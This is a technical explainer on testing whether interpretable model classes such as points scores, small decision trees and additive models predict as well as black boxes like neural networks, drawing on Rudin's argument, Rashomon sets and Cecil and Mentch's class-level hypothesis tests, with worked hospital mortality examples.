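# Testing whether an interpretable model class performs as well as a black-box model

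## The claim being tested and the terms it needs

A person can work through the computation of an interpretable model, such as a points score that fits on an index card. A black-box model, such as a deep neural network, is too complicated for that. Researchers have argued since at least 2001 over how much less accurate, if at all, interpretable models are. The answer matters most in medicine, criminal justice and lending, where someone may have to check or contest a prediction. It varies from task to task. For a single task, researchers can help settle it by fitting both kinds of model on one part of a dataset and comparing their errors on the rest.

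A hospital that wants to predict which new patients are likely to die within 90 days can choose between an interpretable model and a black box. *Survival Modeling Using Deep Learning, Machine Learning, and Statistical Methods* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on 124,873 admissions through the emergency department of Singapore General Hospital. One method produced a points score based on 16 variables, including age, breathing rate and cancer status. Another, DeepSurv, is a deep network that used 60 variables. The paper measured both by the concordance index, roughly the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who died sooner. On 24,974 admissions not used in training, the points score reached 0.867 and the network 0.893. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

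Whether the hospital should take the network depends partly on how much a gap of 0.026 matters for its patients, and partly on whether another readable score predicts better, which the two figures don't show. The hospital wants to learn from its data whether any model its doctors can read predicts as well on this task as the best model they can't read.

### Rudin's argument

The demand to answer this question before deploying a black box owes much to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), Rudin argued that people usually assume, without measuring, that interpretability reduces accuracy. Her example is a chart from a funding announcement by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises.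 The chart was not based on data, and its axes had no units.

Rudin counters the chart with examples. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box for predicting loan default and then explain it. Rudin and her collaborators entered an interpretable model instead, and interpretable models did as well as opaque ones on those data. In criminal justice, a list of three if-then rules predicts arrest within two years from age, sex and number of prior offenses. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that American courts use. Rudin chose these examples as an advocate of interpretable models, and they come mostly from tables of meaningful variables. They show that the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model is sometimes close to zero, so it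 is a mistake to assume there will be one.

Rudin also criticizes the usual compromise, in which an organization keeps the black box and adds an explanation, typically a second, simpler model that imitates the original's outputs. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about a tenth of the cases, and the person reading it may not know which ones. An explanation can mislead even when its outputs match the original's, because it may use different features. For example, a recidivism model might use age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated, an imitation based on race could reproduce many of the model's predictions, and a defendant would then be given a reason the model never used.

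Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. A weaker version would only require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both proposals have critics, whose objections concern deployment more than measurement. Rudin accepts that some application may need a complete black box, though she had not encountered one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

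The condition in the stronger rule is an empirical claim about one task. It may hold for predicting re-arrest in Broward County but not for predicting mortality in Singapore, and no general argument about accuracy and simplicity can settle either case. In *Model Class Selection*, Cecil and Mentch (2025) found little theoretical work on formally detecting when a trade-off exists, and they proposed a test for it.

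A comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out one benefit that Rudin claims. In her work on electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the original data. The larger gains came after people who could read the models found and corrected faults in the data.

### Models, loss and held-out data

Rudin declines to give one definition of interpretability, since what a radiologist can follow differs from what a loan officer can. In practice an interpretable model usually has a restricted form. Three forms come up constantly:

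- A *scoring rule* adds up small whole numbers. One that Rudin reprints, for arrest within three years of release, gives a point for an age between 18 and 24, subtracts one for an age of 40 or more, and adds points for prior arrests. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%.
- A *small decision tree* asks a few yes-or-no questions in sequence and attaches a prediction to each endpoint.
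- An *additive model* sums one curve per variable, so that a reader can inspect the contribution of age without considering anything else.

In this literature, "black box" can mean a model too complicated to follow or one that its owner keeps secret. Rudin suspects that COMPAS is secret but fairly simple. Publishing its formula would end the secrecy. Complexity is the relevant property when someone asks how much accuracy is lost by requiring a model to be interpretable.

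A *model class* is a set of models of one form, such as all decision trees with at most eight endpoints on a given list of variables. A fitting algorithm searches the class and returns one model. The *loss* ℓ is the penalty for one prediction, such as 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. The *risk* of a model h is its expected loss on a new case Z from the same population, written R(h) = E[ℓ(h, Z)].

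Researchers cannot observe the risk directly, so they have to estimate it. The average loss on the *training data* tends to underestimate the risk, because the algorithm chose the model to fit those cases. Researchers therefore keep some cases, the *held-out data*, out of training and use them only to measure performance. Wang and colleagues trained on 70% of admissions, used 10% to tune settings and measured performance on the remaining 20%. The tuning cases cannot also serve as held-out data, because they influenced which version of each model was kept.

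The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher, so a claim that two models are "equally accurate" is meaningful only if it specifies the measure. In a second cohort, Asian patients from an American intensive-care database, DeepSurv had a slightly better concordance index than the readable score (0.794 against 0.788). But the readable score did better on the Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, so lower is better (0.126 against 0.147). The confidence intervals in this cohort were wide and overlapped heavily, so neither ordering is secure.

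### What a test can get wrong

Held-out data are a sample, so the model with the lower average loss in the sample may not have the lower risk. A statistical test sets how large a difference must be before anyone acts on it.

In an invented example, a readable score and a neural network classify the same 1,000 held-out patients. On 100 of them, exactly one model is right. The *null hypothesis*, the claim that the test looks for evidence against, is that the score makes no more errors in the population than the network does. If the two are equally good, each of the 100 disagreements is like the toss of a fair coin. The analyst decides to reject the null hypothesis if the network is right on at least 59 of them. A fair coin comes up heads at least 59 times in 100 tosses with a probability of about 4.4%. This probability is the *false rejection rate*, or type I error rate, and it is below the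 customary limit of 5%.

*Power* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false. Suppose the network would win 55% of such disagreements in the long run, which here makes its error rate one percentage point lower. The analyst's rule would then detect the difference only about 24% of the time. For the same two models with 10,000 patients and 1,000 disagreements, a threshold of 527 keeps the false rejection rate under 5% and raises the power to about 93%. Finding no difference in the small sample is therefore weak evidence that the models perform equally well.

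### Many good models

The usual argument that an interpretable model can perform as well as a black-box model starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often have about the same minimum error. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a Japanese film whose witnesses give incompatible accounts of one incident. For example, an analyst who wants the best linear regression on five of 30 variables has about 140,000 subsets to choose from, and generally many come within 1.0% of the lowest squared error while using quite different variables. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

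The *Rashomon set* makes this precise. It contains every model h in a class H whose risk is within a tolerance ε of that of the best member, h*, so that R(h) ≤ R(h*) + ε. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the set by average loss on the training data, since the true risk is unknown. If the best tree in a class misclassifies 20% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, every tree with an error of 21% or less is in the set. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) also allows a relative tolerance. A relative tolerance of 1% would put the cutoff at 20.2%, which is much stricter than a tolerance of one percentage point, although the two are easily confused in conversation.

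Rudin argues that if a great many models with diverse predictions are nearly as good as the best, some of them are probably simple. Semenova and colleagues prove versions of this under assumptions, chiefly that the simpler class can closely approximate the more complex one. Measuring this set of near-best models is often hard, so Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a rule of thumb that if several different algorithms perform about equally well, the set is probably large. The set also tends to be larger when the outcome is noisy. The inputs don't fully determine death after admission, for example, so no model can predict it perfectly and many perform about equally well. This gives the Singapore hospital a reason to search for a better score, but it still has to measure the size of the gap on its own patients.

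Breiman himself concluded the opposite, that accuracy generally requires complexity, and called this the Occam dilemma. As evidence, he compared single decision trees with random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. The forests had lower test error on all ten datasets he used. The difference was small on diabetes data (24.2% against 25.3%) and larger on handwritten letters (3.4% against 12.4%). He graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

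### This model, or any model in the class

Every tree in that comparison came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that Breiman helped invent. CART splits and prunes by rules of thumb and does not search for the best tree overall. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that "not every decision tree is a CART tree", so a weak result for CART is little evidence about trees in general. She adds that by "simple" Breiman seems to have meant CART trees and linear models, which cannot represent, for example, a risk that falls with age and then levels off. She does not rerun his ten datasets in her reply, so it remains unknown how much of the nine-point gap on letters a better small tree would close. Her logical point holds without that test, and she repeated it in her April keynote to the professional society INFORMS, which reported in *Amazing Things Come from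 Having Many Good Models* (2026) her argument that earlier researchers confused the limits of algorithms with the limits of model classes.

In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) predicted deaths in intensive care with points scores from two algorithms. Scores from AutoScore did substantially worse than the other machine-learning models. Scores from their own algorithm, GroupFasterRisk, were roughly on par with the black boxes, although random forests still had the highest figures. An analyst who tried only AutoScore and confused the algorithm with the model class might have rejected points scores altogether.

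The readable score in Singapore came from AutoScore-Survival, the version of AutoScore for time-to-event data. Its 0.867 is the performance of one fitted score, and the intensive-care result gives reason to suspect that a better one exists, though the patients and the outcome differ. Part of the gap may also come from the score using only 16 variables, since gradient boosting, a black-box method, reached only 0.880 when it also used 16. A conventional Cox regression on all 60 variables reached 0.879. Wang and colleagues rate that regression as highly interpretable, but a doctor might disagree because it has 60 coefficients.

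We therefore need to ask whether the fitted interpretable model has a risk as low as that of the *comparator*, the fitted black box, and whether any model in the interpretable class does. The fitted model can never beat the best in its class, so if its risk is low enough, the answer to both questions is yes, but if it falls short, another model in the class may still succeed. Rudin's rule concerns the class, because its condition is that an equally accurate interpretable model *exists*. The comparator may also fall short of the best in its own class, and a poorly trained network can make a mediocre score look adequate.

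For a few model classes, it is becoming possible to examine nearly all the good models. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) recover almost the whole Rashomon set of small decision trees, using orders of magnitude less time and memory than before. For other classes, analysts mostly vary an algorithm's settings and keep the best result. Ewald and colleagues point out that this generally reaches only part of the class, so even extensive tuning can miss a good model. Showing that a class contains no good model requires a claim about every member, including those nobody has fitted. Cecil and Mentch set out to test this kind of claim.

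## Testing whole classes of models instead of single models

Cecil and Mentch built their test for whole classes of models from methods for a smaller problem, identifying which of several candidate models might be the best.

### From one winner to a set of candidates

Analysts usually pick a model by *cross-validation*. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, predict each part with models fitted on the other nine, and keep the candidate with the lowest average loss. *Black-Box Model Confidence Sets Using Cross-Validation with High-Dimensional Gaussian Comparison* (Kissel and Lei, 2022) compares this procedure's weakness to the "winner's curse", because the candidate that comes first may have done so by luck. *Cross-Validation with Confidence* (Lei, 2017) gives a simple example in which the outcomes are pure noise around zero. One candidate always predicts zero. The other predicts the average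 of the training outcomes and is always slightly worse. But if the analyst trains on half of the data and compares squared errors on the other half, the worse candidate wins about 35% of the time, and collecting more data does not lower that figure.

Statisticians have responded by reporting a set of candidates instead of a winner. In *The Model Confidence Set*, Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) repeatedly test whether all the remaining candidates are equally good, and drop a poor performer each time the test rejects equality. In large samples, the final set contains all of the best candidates with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the false rejection rate the analyst accepts. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) start from a reference model chosen in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses, and collect every model in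 a class whose risk is at most ε above the reference's. They prove finite-sample bounds on properties of these models, such as how heavily a good model can rely on one variable.

For each fitted model, Lei tests the null hypothesis that no other fitted candidate has a lower risk. In large samples, the set of models he does not reject contains the best fitted model with probability at least 1 − α. Kissel and Lei supplied the theory for the cross-validated version of this set. Their theory allows more candidates than training cases, but requires that changing one training case barely alters any candidate's loss.

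An analyst who has a set of models that the data do not rule out can choose the simplest one. According to *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025), this rule selects the relevant variables in a standard linear regression problem as the amount of data grows, under fairly strong conditions, whereas ordinary cross-validation does not. Someone who prefers interpretable models would like to apply the same rule to classes of models and use the simplest class that the data do not rule out.

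Lei's set does not support that step, because its members are individual fitted models. If a points score from AutoScore is excluded from the set, another points score that nobody fitted may still be as good as any model that remains. Ewald and colleagues come closer by searching several model classes at once for near-best models, treating the class as one more setting to vary. Their search can still miss a good model.

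### The hypotheses

Let H₁, …, H_d be the classes under comparison. For each class, take the lowest risk that its members can attain:

R*_j = inf { R(h) : h in H_j }

The infimum, written inf, is the minimum or, if no single member reaches a minimum, the value that members can approach as closely as one likes. The target of Cecil and Mentch is

Θ = { j : R*_j ≤ R*_k for every k },

which is the set of classes whose lowest attainable risk equals the lowest over all the classes. Suppose that the best points score would misclassify 18% of patients in the population, the best small tree 20% and the best neural network 18%. Then Θ contains points scores and networks but not trees. If the best network had an error of 17.9% instead, points scores would drop out of Θ as well, because the definition has no tolerance. (The tests do allow for a small tolerance ε.)

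For a class r, the null hypothesis is that r belongs to Θ, meaning that r contains an optimal model. The alternative is that some other class contains a better model than any in r. The analyst tests each class of interest, and the classes that the tests do not reject form the confidence set Θ̂.

When r is the interpretable class, rejecting it is evidence that requiring interpretability reduces accuracy on this task. If the class stays in Θ̂, it may be optimal, or there may be too little data to show that it isn't.

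"Optimal" here means best among the classes that the analyst chose to compare, so a class left out of the comparison might perform better than all of them. If the black-box class contains every interpretable model as a special case, it always belongs to Θ, and the only question is whether the interpretable class does too.

The test also needs a loss defined for one case at a time. The concordance index in the Singapore comparison is computed from pairs of patients, so the hospital would first have to switch to a loss such as the squared error of the predicted 90-day risk.

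### Keeping each optimal class, or all of them

If every test has a false rejection rate of at most α, then each class in Θ appears in Θ̂ with probability at least 1 − α. Cecil and Mentch prove this guarantee, which they call *point-wise coverage*. It is weaker than *uniform coverage*, which guarantees that Θ̂ contains all the optimal classes at once with probability at least 1 − α.

One of their simulations illustrates the gap. It has six features, and the outcome depends on three of them. Each of the 63 nonempty subsets of features defines a class of linear models, and the eight classes that include all three relevant features are optimal. The class with all six features contains the others and needs no test, so seven optimal classes could be excluded by mistake. At α = 0.1, each of the seven has at least a 90% chance of being kept. The chance of keeping all seven is guaranteed to be only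 at least 30%, because seven 10% chances of error can add up to 70%. The actual chance may well be higher, because tests on the same data tend to make errors together.

Testing each class at level α/d restores the guarantee. With 62 tests at a level of 0.1/62, or about 0.16%, the confidence set contains all the optimal classes at least 90% of the time. Such strict tests have less power, so they also remove fewer of the bad classes. Cecil and Mentch mention that the analyst could build a first confidence set from part of the data and use its size to choose a less strict level.

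Hansen and colleagues get uniform coverage for their set of models without dividing α. Their procedure stops at the first test that does not reject. In large samples, it removes all the inferior candidates before it could remove an optimal one. It then loses an optimal candidate only if the test wrongly rejects the hypothesis that the remaining candidates are equally good, which happens with probability at most α.

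An analyst who compares one interpretable class with one black box usually cares about a single null hypothesis and needs no correction for multiple testing. The correction matters when, for example, a hospital tests points scores, small trees and additive models against a network and wants to be confident of keeping every class that is as good as the network.

### The uniform route: rejecting every member

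Cecil and Mentch prove two results that turn a given test for single models into a test for a class of models. The only requirement is that the single-model test has at most probability α of rejecting a model whose risk is within ε of the lowest risk among the models compared.

Their Proposition 1 describes the *uniform* route. The analyst applies the model-level test to every member of the class and rejects the class only if the test rejects every member.

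If the null hypothesis is true, the class contains a model h* whose risk is optimal, or within ε of optimal if no member reaches the infimum. The analyst rejects the class only if the model-level test rejects every member, including h*. That test rejects h* with probability at most α, so the class-level test also has a false rejection rate of at most α, even if the analyst doesn't know which member is h*.

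Each of a million models can be tested at the 5% level without dividing that level by a million, because the class stays in as long as h* does, and wrongly rejecting another member does not by itself cause an error. Division is necessary when any single false rejection would cause an error, as with the 62 classes above. The result also holds at any sample size for which the model-level guarantee holds, so it need not depend on having a lot of data.

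*Multiple Testing in Generalized Universal Inference* (Dey, Martin and Williams, 2024) describes a test that assigns each model in a class a number measuring the evidence against it, and rejects the class only if the smallest of these numbers exceeds a threshold.

The uniform approach makes large classes hard to reject. If a class has a million models that are all slightly worse than the network, one of them may well get a good score on the held-out cases by chance, and one such model is enough to prevent the class from being rejected.

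It also requires a search through the whole class, or a calculation that replaces the search. Cecil and Mentch list the classes for which researchers have worked out suitable procedures:

- linear models, including versions with a penalty on large coefficients
- kernel methods, which are linear models on transformed inputs
- rule lists and sparse decision trees
- sparse additive models
- random forests whose trees are already fixed, so that only the way of combining them varies

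For trees, the usual technique is branch and bound, which discards a whole family of trees when a calculation shows that none of them can have a low enough loss. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also describes a method that lists sparse trees in order, starting with the best, so that an analyst can stop early. Some faster methods find nearly all of the good trees. The missed trees hardly matter for exploring a dataset, but they might matter for the uniform route, because they could include the only model that would have kept the class from being ruled out.

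Nobody can yet do this search for ordinary random forests or neural networks. In the simulation with 63 feature subsets, Cecil and Mentch had to omit the uniform route when the classes consisted of random forests. Fisher and colleagues say that computing their Rashomon-set quantities for neural networks is an open problem. This limitation is less serious than it sounds, because analysts normally want to test the interpretable class, several of the searchable classes are interpretable, and the black box is needed only as a comparator.

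### The selective route: testing one fitted member

Proposition 2 describes the *selective* route, which takes much less computation. The analyst fits one model from the class, applies the model-level test to it, and rejects the class if the test rejects that model.

Used carelessly, this would confuse an algorithm with a model class. Cecil and Mentch avoid that mistake by placing a condition on the fitting algorithm. As the data grow, the probability that the fitted model's risk is within ε of the lowest risk in its class must approach one.

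The proof divides the possible samples into two groups. In the first, the fitted model is within ε of the best in its class. If the null hypothesis is true, the fitted model is also within ε of the best in any class, so the model-level test rejects it with probability at most α. In the second group, the fitted model is poor and the test may always reject it, but the probability of drawing such a sample shrinks to zero as the sample size grows. The false rejection rate is therefore at most α in the limit. The proposition doesn't guarantee this bound for any particular sample size.

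An algorithm meets the condition if it finds the model in the class with the lowest training loss, or nearly the lowest, and training losses converge to the true risks throughout the class. Ordinary least squares does this for linear regression with a fixed list of variables. CART is not guaranteed to meet the condition for trees, and the intensive-care results give reason to doubt that AutoScore meets it for points scores. The Singapore hospital would therefore need a better algorithm for fitting points scores before it could use the selective route to reject them in general, even if it switched to a suitable loss and its AutoScore model performed clearly worse than the network.

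In practice, the fitted model's shortfall mainly has to be small compared with the sampling error of the comparison, even when ε is so small that the condition looks almost impossible to meet. In one simulation, Cecil and Mentch set ε to a millionth. A linear regression with ten coefficients and a noise variance of 1 would need about ten million training cases to bring its expected excess risk down to that level. With 1,000 training cases, its expected excess risk is about 0.01. But if the difference in loss varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 1, its average over 1,000 held-out cases has a standard error of about 0.03, three times the shortfall.

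This also explains how the selective route can fail in large samples. Cecil and Mentch simulate an outcome that depends equally on three features, and compare two classes of linear models that each leave out a different feature. The two classes are equally good, so the null hypothesis is true. But when the training set is much smaller than the held-out set, the test rejects the null far too often, even with a very large sample. With so many held-out cases, the test is precise enough to detect differences between the fitted models that are due only to poor training. Cecil and Mentch therefore keep the training set at least as large as the held-out set in their main experiments. They also offer a more cautious version of the test, which replaces the fitted model's held-out loss with the lowest held-out loss of any model in the class. This version kept false rejections under control in the example,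 but it again requires a class that the analyst can search.

Small samples can also cause too many false rejections. In the feature-selection simulation, with 200 cases and random forests as the classes under test, the false rejection rate rose above the intended 10% when the signal was weak. Cecil and Mentch explain that the fitted forests may not have been close to the best forests in their classes.

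### A weak comparator

The near-optimality condition applies only to the class under test. Under the null hypothesis, this class contains a model at least as good as every model in every other class, including any poorly trained network. The best points score is then at least as good as the comparator, however the comparator was produced. Cecil and Mentch therefore allow the comparator to come from any other class. The analyst must still choose and fit it without looking at the held-out cases, because picking the network that does best on them would bring back the winner's curse.

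A weak comparator reduces the test's power. Suppose the best points score has an error of 20% and the best network 18%, so the null hypothesis is false. If the hospital's network is badly trained and also has an error of 20%, the test will rarely reject the null, because that network is no more accurate than the best points score. Points scores then stay in the confidence set even though a better network exists.

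Fitting the interpretable model poorly has a worse effect. Suppose the best points score and the best network both have an error of 18%, but the hospital's algorithm returns a score with an error of 20%. With enough held-out cases, the test under the selective route will reject points scores almost every time, even though the class contains a model as good as the network.

Showing that interpretability reduces accuracy therefore requires putting most of the effort into fitting the interpretable model. The guarantee on false rejections would not stop someone from keeping the interpretable class in the set by training the network badly.

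### Confidence bounds for a Rashomon set

The hospital cannot use a class-level test to find out which points scores are good. It needs the Rashomon set for that, and the set that an analyst computes from a sample can differ from the one in the population. A model with a low true risk may, by chance, perform badly enough in the sample to fall outside the tolerance.

Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, correct for this by widening the tolerance. They consider all models in a finite class whose true loss is at most some threshold. For a loss between 0 and 1, they raise the threshold in the sample by

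√( ln(C/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of cases and C is an upper bound on how many models meet the threshold in the population. The number of models in the class will always do for C. The widened sample set then contains every model in the population set with a probability of at least 1 − δ. (The full result adds an allowance for the penalty on model size that most search algorithms need.)

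For a class of a million trees, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the addition is about 2.9 percentage points. An analyst who wants every tree with a true error of 20% or less must therefore list every tree with a sample error of up to 22.9%. The list will also include trees whose true error is above 20%.

Much of that allowance is needed to catch all the good trees. If the analyst only wants to know whether the class contains any tree with a true error of 20% or less, the argument behind the uniform route applies. One such tree is enough, so the calculation only has to allow for the chance that this tree's sample error is unusually high, and an allowance of 1.2 points is enough for that. If no tree has a sample error of 21.2% or less, the analyst can reject, at the 5% level, the claim that the class contains a tree with a true error of 20% or less.

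Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, study linear regression, where a model is a choice of variables fitted by least squares. Their Rashomon set contains every model whose risk is at most 1 + ε times the lowest. To bound this set, they build an *inner set* and an *outer set* from the data. With probability at least 1 − α, the Rashomon set contains the whole inner set and lies within the outer set. This holds for all values of ε at once, so an analyst may choose ε after seeing the data.

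To build the two sets, Cui and Yang first compute a confidence region for the strengths of the variables' signals. For each model, they then calculate how far its risk would be above or below the allowed maximum at every point in the region. A model goes into the inner set if its risk does not exceed the maximum at any point, and into the outer set if this is true of at least one point.

The inner set can support the claim that a particular short model is nearly as good as the best candidate, which a failure to reject cannot do. Its size is also a lower bound on the number of near-best models. These models may not be consecutive in size if the variables are not added in order of importance. For example, regressions on the first five and the first nine variables may both be near-best while the regression on the first seven is not, so a search that stops as soon as the risk rises can miss good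 models.

The bounds can be loose when many variables have effects about as small as the noise in their estimates. The inner set may then contain very few models and the outer set very many, although the coverage guarantee still holds. The constructions also assume independent Gaussian errors with equal variance and use the algebra of least squares, so they do not apply to trees, points scores or neural networks.

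## The test from one split of the data

The uniform and selective routes both need a test for single models. Cecil and Mentch offer a large-sample test, which they use in most of their experiments. They also offer an alternative called universal inference, which can control false rejections at any sample size if a further condition holds.

### From the split to the statistic

The large-sample test has five steps:

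1. Split the data at random into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Fit the interpretable model h and the comparator g on the training set.
3. For each held-out case Z, compute the difference in loss, D = ℓ(h, Z) − ℓ(g, Z). A positive value means that the comparator predicted that case better.
4. Average the differences over the m held-out cases and divide the average by its standard error, s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the differences.
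5. Reject the null hypothesis if the result exceeds a quantile of the normal distribution, which is 1.645 for a false rejection rate of 5%.

Statisticians call the division in step 4 *studentization*. The null hypothesis for the two fitted models is R(h) ≤ R(g), so only a large positive result is evidence against it.

The split makes the differences independent of one another. If the analyst computed them on the training cases, each case would influence the differences on all the others, because both models were trained on it. With a split, both models are fixed before they are applied to the held-out cases, so each difference depends on only one held-out case. Independent cases therefore give independent differences, whose common mean is R(h) − R(g). By the central limit theorem, the average of many such differences is approximately normal. If the two risks are equal, the average divided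 by its standard error exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time, and if the interpretable model has the lower risk, it does so less often.

This argument does not depend on a theory of how neural networks learn. The black-box model could be a commercial product whose maker reveals nothing about its training, as long as the held-out cases were not used to train it.

The cases may still be related, for example when one patient accounts for several admissions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to comparing language models, recommends a clustered standard error for tests whose questions come in groups, because it allows for correlation within each group. A hospital could cluster the errors by patient, or put all of a patient's admissions on the same side of the split.

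The theorem behind the test also requires that a few very large differences do not dominate the average. A bounded loss ensures this if the variance of the differences does not shrink to zero. Cecil and Mentch expect that milder conditions would be enough, and they cite related work that combines sample splitting with the central limit theorem, including *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025).

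A hospital may have several black boxes and not know which is the strongest comparator. For models that are already trained, Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, use half of the test cases to pick the strongest rival of the model in question and the other half to run the one-sided test against that rival. The rival counts as fixed because the second half had no influence on the choice. The guarantee holds in large samples however many rivals there are, even if several are exactly tied. Kim and Ramdas also suggest picking the rival whose lead is largest relative to the noise in that lead, because a small, steady lead can be easier to confirm than a larger, erratic one.

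### A worked example

Suppose that a hospital fits an additive model and a neural network, and uses both to classify 1,000 held-out patients. The numbers are invented:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model right | 864 | 24 |
| Additive model wrong | 36 | 76 |

The additive model makes 112 errors and the network makes 100. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so D is 1 for the 36 patients on whom only the additive model is wrong, −1 for the 24 on whom only the network is wrong, and 0 for everyone else. The mean difference is 12/1,000 = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

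The squared differences add up to 60, so the variance is about 60/1,000 − 0.012², or 0.0599. Its square root is 0.245, and dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of 0.0077. The statistic is 0.012/0.0077 = 1.55. This is below 1.645, so the hospital does not reject the null hypothesis, but this does not show that the additive model is as good as the network.

The calculation accounts for both models having classified the same patients. If the hospital had treated the two error rates as coming from separate groups of 1,000, the standard error would have been 0.0138 and the statistic only 0.87. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the variance of a difference as the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Here the covariance is large because the models share 76 of their errors. Patients who are hard for one model are mostly hard for the other, and pairing removes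 that shared variation.

With right-or-wrong losses, the hospital could instead treat the 60 disagreements as coin tosses. This is McNemar's test, one of the paired tests in *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models. The library uses exact binomial probabilities for fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation otherwise, but the exact probability is easy to compute for 60 as well. A fair coin gives at least 36 heads in 60 tosses with a probability of 7.8%, so this test also does not reject the null hypothesis.

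The two tests can disagree near the threshold. If there had been one more patient on whom only the additive model erred, making the split 37 to 24, the large-sample statistic would have been 1.67 and the hospital would have rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level. With the exact test, the probability would have been 6.2% and the hospital would not have rejected it. The hospital should therefore choose its test before it sees the held-out results.

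### A tolerance on the wrong scale

Cecil and Mentch intend their tolerance ε as the amount by which a black box must lower the loss before the trade-off matters. But the rule they print adds ε to the normal quantile. It rejects if

mean difference > standard error × (1.645 + ε).

This multiplies the tolerance by the standard error. A tolerance in units of loss has to come off the mean difference instead, so that the analyst rejects if

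mean difference − ε > standard error × 1.645.

Suppose the hospital considers one percentage point unimportant and sets ε to 0.01. Without a tolerance, it would reject at a mean difference above 0.0127. The printed rule raises this threshold only to 0.0128, so the tolerance has almost no effect. The corrected rule raises it to 0.0227.

More data make the discrepancy worse. With 100,000 held-out patients and a similar rate of disagreement, the standard error is about 0.0008 and the printed threshold is about 0.0013. If the true difference were 0.005, half the largest difference the hospital considers unimportant, the printed rule would reject almost every time. The corrected rule, with a threshold of about 0.0113, would reject extremely rarely.

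The error also affects the published proof. The argument works if the fitted model's risk is no higher than the comparator's, but it generally fails if the risk is higher by an amount within the tolerance, a case the tolerance was meant to allow. The paper's experiments are unaffected because they set the tolerance ε close to zero. A test with a non-negligible tolerance needs the corrected rule.

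The paper's formula for the spread of the differences also lacks a square root. This is evidently a misprint, since the proof treats the quantity as a standard deviation. The formula as printed would give a statistic of 6.3 in the hospital example instead of 1.55.

### When the fitted model falls short of its class

The selective route can fail if the fitted model is not close to the best in its class. This happened in the simulation with two equally good classes of linear models, where the features are independent with coefficients of 1 and the noise has a variance of 1. Cecil and Mentch trained on n/2, √n or ∛n of the n cases and tested on the rest. The two smaller training sets produced too many false rejections.

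A calculation from their set-up shows how large the effect is. The gap in risk between the two fitted models, which is due only to luck in training, depends on the number of training cases, while the standard error depends on the number of held-out cases. For a total of one million cases, the approximate values are:

| Training cases | Typical accidental gap in risk | Standard error of the test |
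|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.0035 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0035 |

With half of the data in the training set, the gap is negligible. With 1,000 training cases, it is about as large as the standard error. If the training set grows as √n, this ratio stays the same as n grows, so the false rejection rate does not converge to 5%. With 100 training cases, the gap is about 14 times the standard error. The result then depends almost entirely on which model happened to turn out better in training, and the test wrongly rejects the interpretable class nearly half the time.

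With cube-root training sets, the gap would fall below the paper's tolerance of a millionth only at around 10²⁰ cases. Even then, only the corrected rule would control the false rejections, because under the printed rule the tolerance shrinks along with the standard error and stays smaller than the gap.

Poor fitting can also matter at an ordinary sample size. In the feature-selection simulation with 200 cases, the test rejected the class of random forests that used the three relevant features too often whenever the variance of the signal was at most twice that of the noise. The single-split test fitted 30 trees to half of the data. Those 100 cases were probably too few, because a forest may need many more to come close to the best in its class.

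The more cautious version of the test uses the lowest held-out loss in the class. It works for much the same reason as the uniform route. If the class contains a model as good as the comparator, the lowest held-out loss can't be higher than that model's. The test still uses the fitted model, but only to estimate the standard error.

This protection reduces the test's power only slightly when the class is small. In a linear regression with ten coefficients, a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 held-out cases, the lowest held-out loss is typically about 0.01 below that of the best model in the class. If the differences in loss have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their average is about 0.03, three times as large. The test loses more power as the class becomes more flexible. If a class is flexible enough to fit every held-out outcome perfectly, its lowest held-out loss is zero and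 the test can never reject it.

### A deep network as the class under test

An analyst can use the same steps to ask whether a class of neural networks contains a model as good as a certain additive model. A rejection then supports much less, because the fitted network may not be close to the best one in the class. Nobody can search all the networks of a given architecture, and the network that training produces depends on the random starting point, the step size and the length of training. The cautious version of the test does not help, because a large network can usually fit the held-out cases perfectly.

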